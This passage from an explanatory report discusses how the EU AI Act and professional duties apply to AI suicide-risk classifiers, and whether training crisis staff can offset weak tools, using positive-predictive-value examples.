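It's also unclear which suicide-detection systems count as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching emergency services or triage patients in emergency healthcare (reproduced by SpringLex, 2024). A classifier that ranks a crisis line's queue does something similar, but a text conversation with a volunteer may not count as emergency healthcare. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment until 23 July 2026. Under the draft, emergency triage systems may qualify as high-risk, according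 to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

For public services, one high-risk category under the EU AI Act is systems that decide who is eligible for essential services. A draft example from the European Commission excludes software that only identifies people who need preventive care. The exclusion doesn't apply if the output sets priorities among those people, which is the purpose of many crisis classifiers. According to Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect the classification, so a service can't avoid the high-risk class by having a person check every flag. The Act's definition of emotion recognition is unlikely to matter here because it covers only systems that use biometric data, and written messages are not normally biometric data.

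Professional duties can apply even where the AI Act does not. Teismann and colleagues note that clinicians in many countries are expected to explore suicidal thoughts in a structured way, and that failing to do so can have legal consequences if the patient dies. Because what was knowable matters in law, an audit can also create obligations. For example, a school that has found its software misses messages in Spanish will struggle to argue later that nobody could have known about the problem.

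### Can training make up for a poor tool?

Critics argue that training is the wrong remedy. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Two experiments described earlier support the idea that design matters, because changing the display changed what clinicians did without any extra training. In the hotline experiment, clinicians followed a biased model only when it recommended an action, and at Vanderbilt a pop-up prompted far more assessments than an icon.

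Training also does not correct the software's own errors, including the cases it never flags. Once a service has trained its reviewers, it may find it easier to blame one of them for a death than to admit it bought a bad product. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, reports a proposal by a researcher named Green to put the burden on institutions instead. An organisation would have to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and then submit it to democratic review.

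Even a good tool can do harm in untrained hands. At Cerebral, CMD-1 had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 66%, which is excellent for this kind of work, but a service that sent police to everyone it flagged would have sent them to the wrong person about a third of the time. No design can remove that problem while true cases remain rare. Someone also has to recognise poor tools, which a manager who can't calculate a PPV is unlikely to do.

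The critics are right that a school whose alerts have a PPV of 3% should change the software or stop using it before paying for training. Of 40 alerts, about one would be a true case, and even a perfectly trained counsellor would spend most of her effort on the other 39. At a PPV of 30%, training is worth the money, provided that staff have the authority to use what they learn. For example, a counsellor who knows that the system misses messages in Spanish needs to be able to get the settings changed, or at least to have a Spanish-speaking colleague check in with students who write in Spanish.
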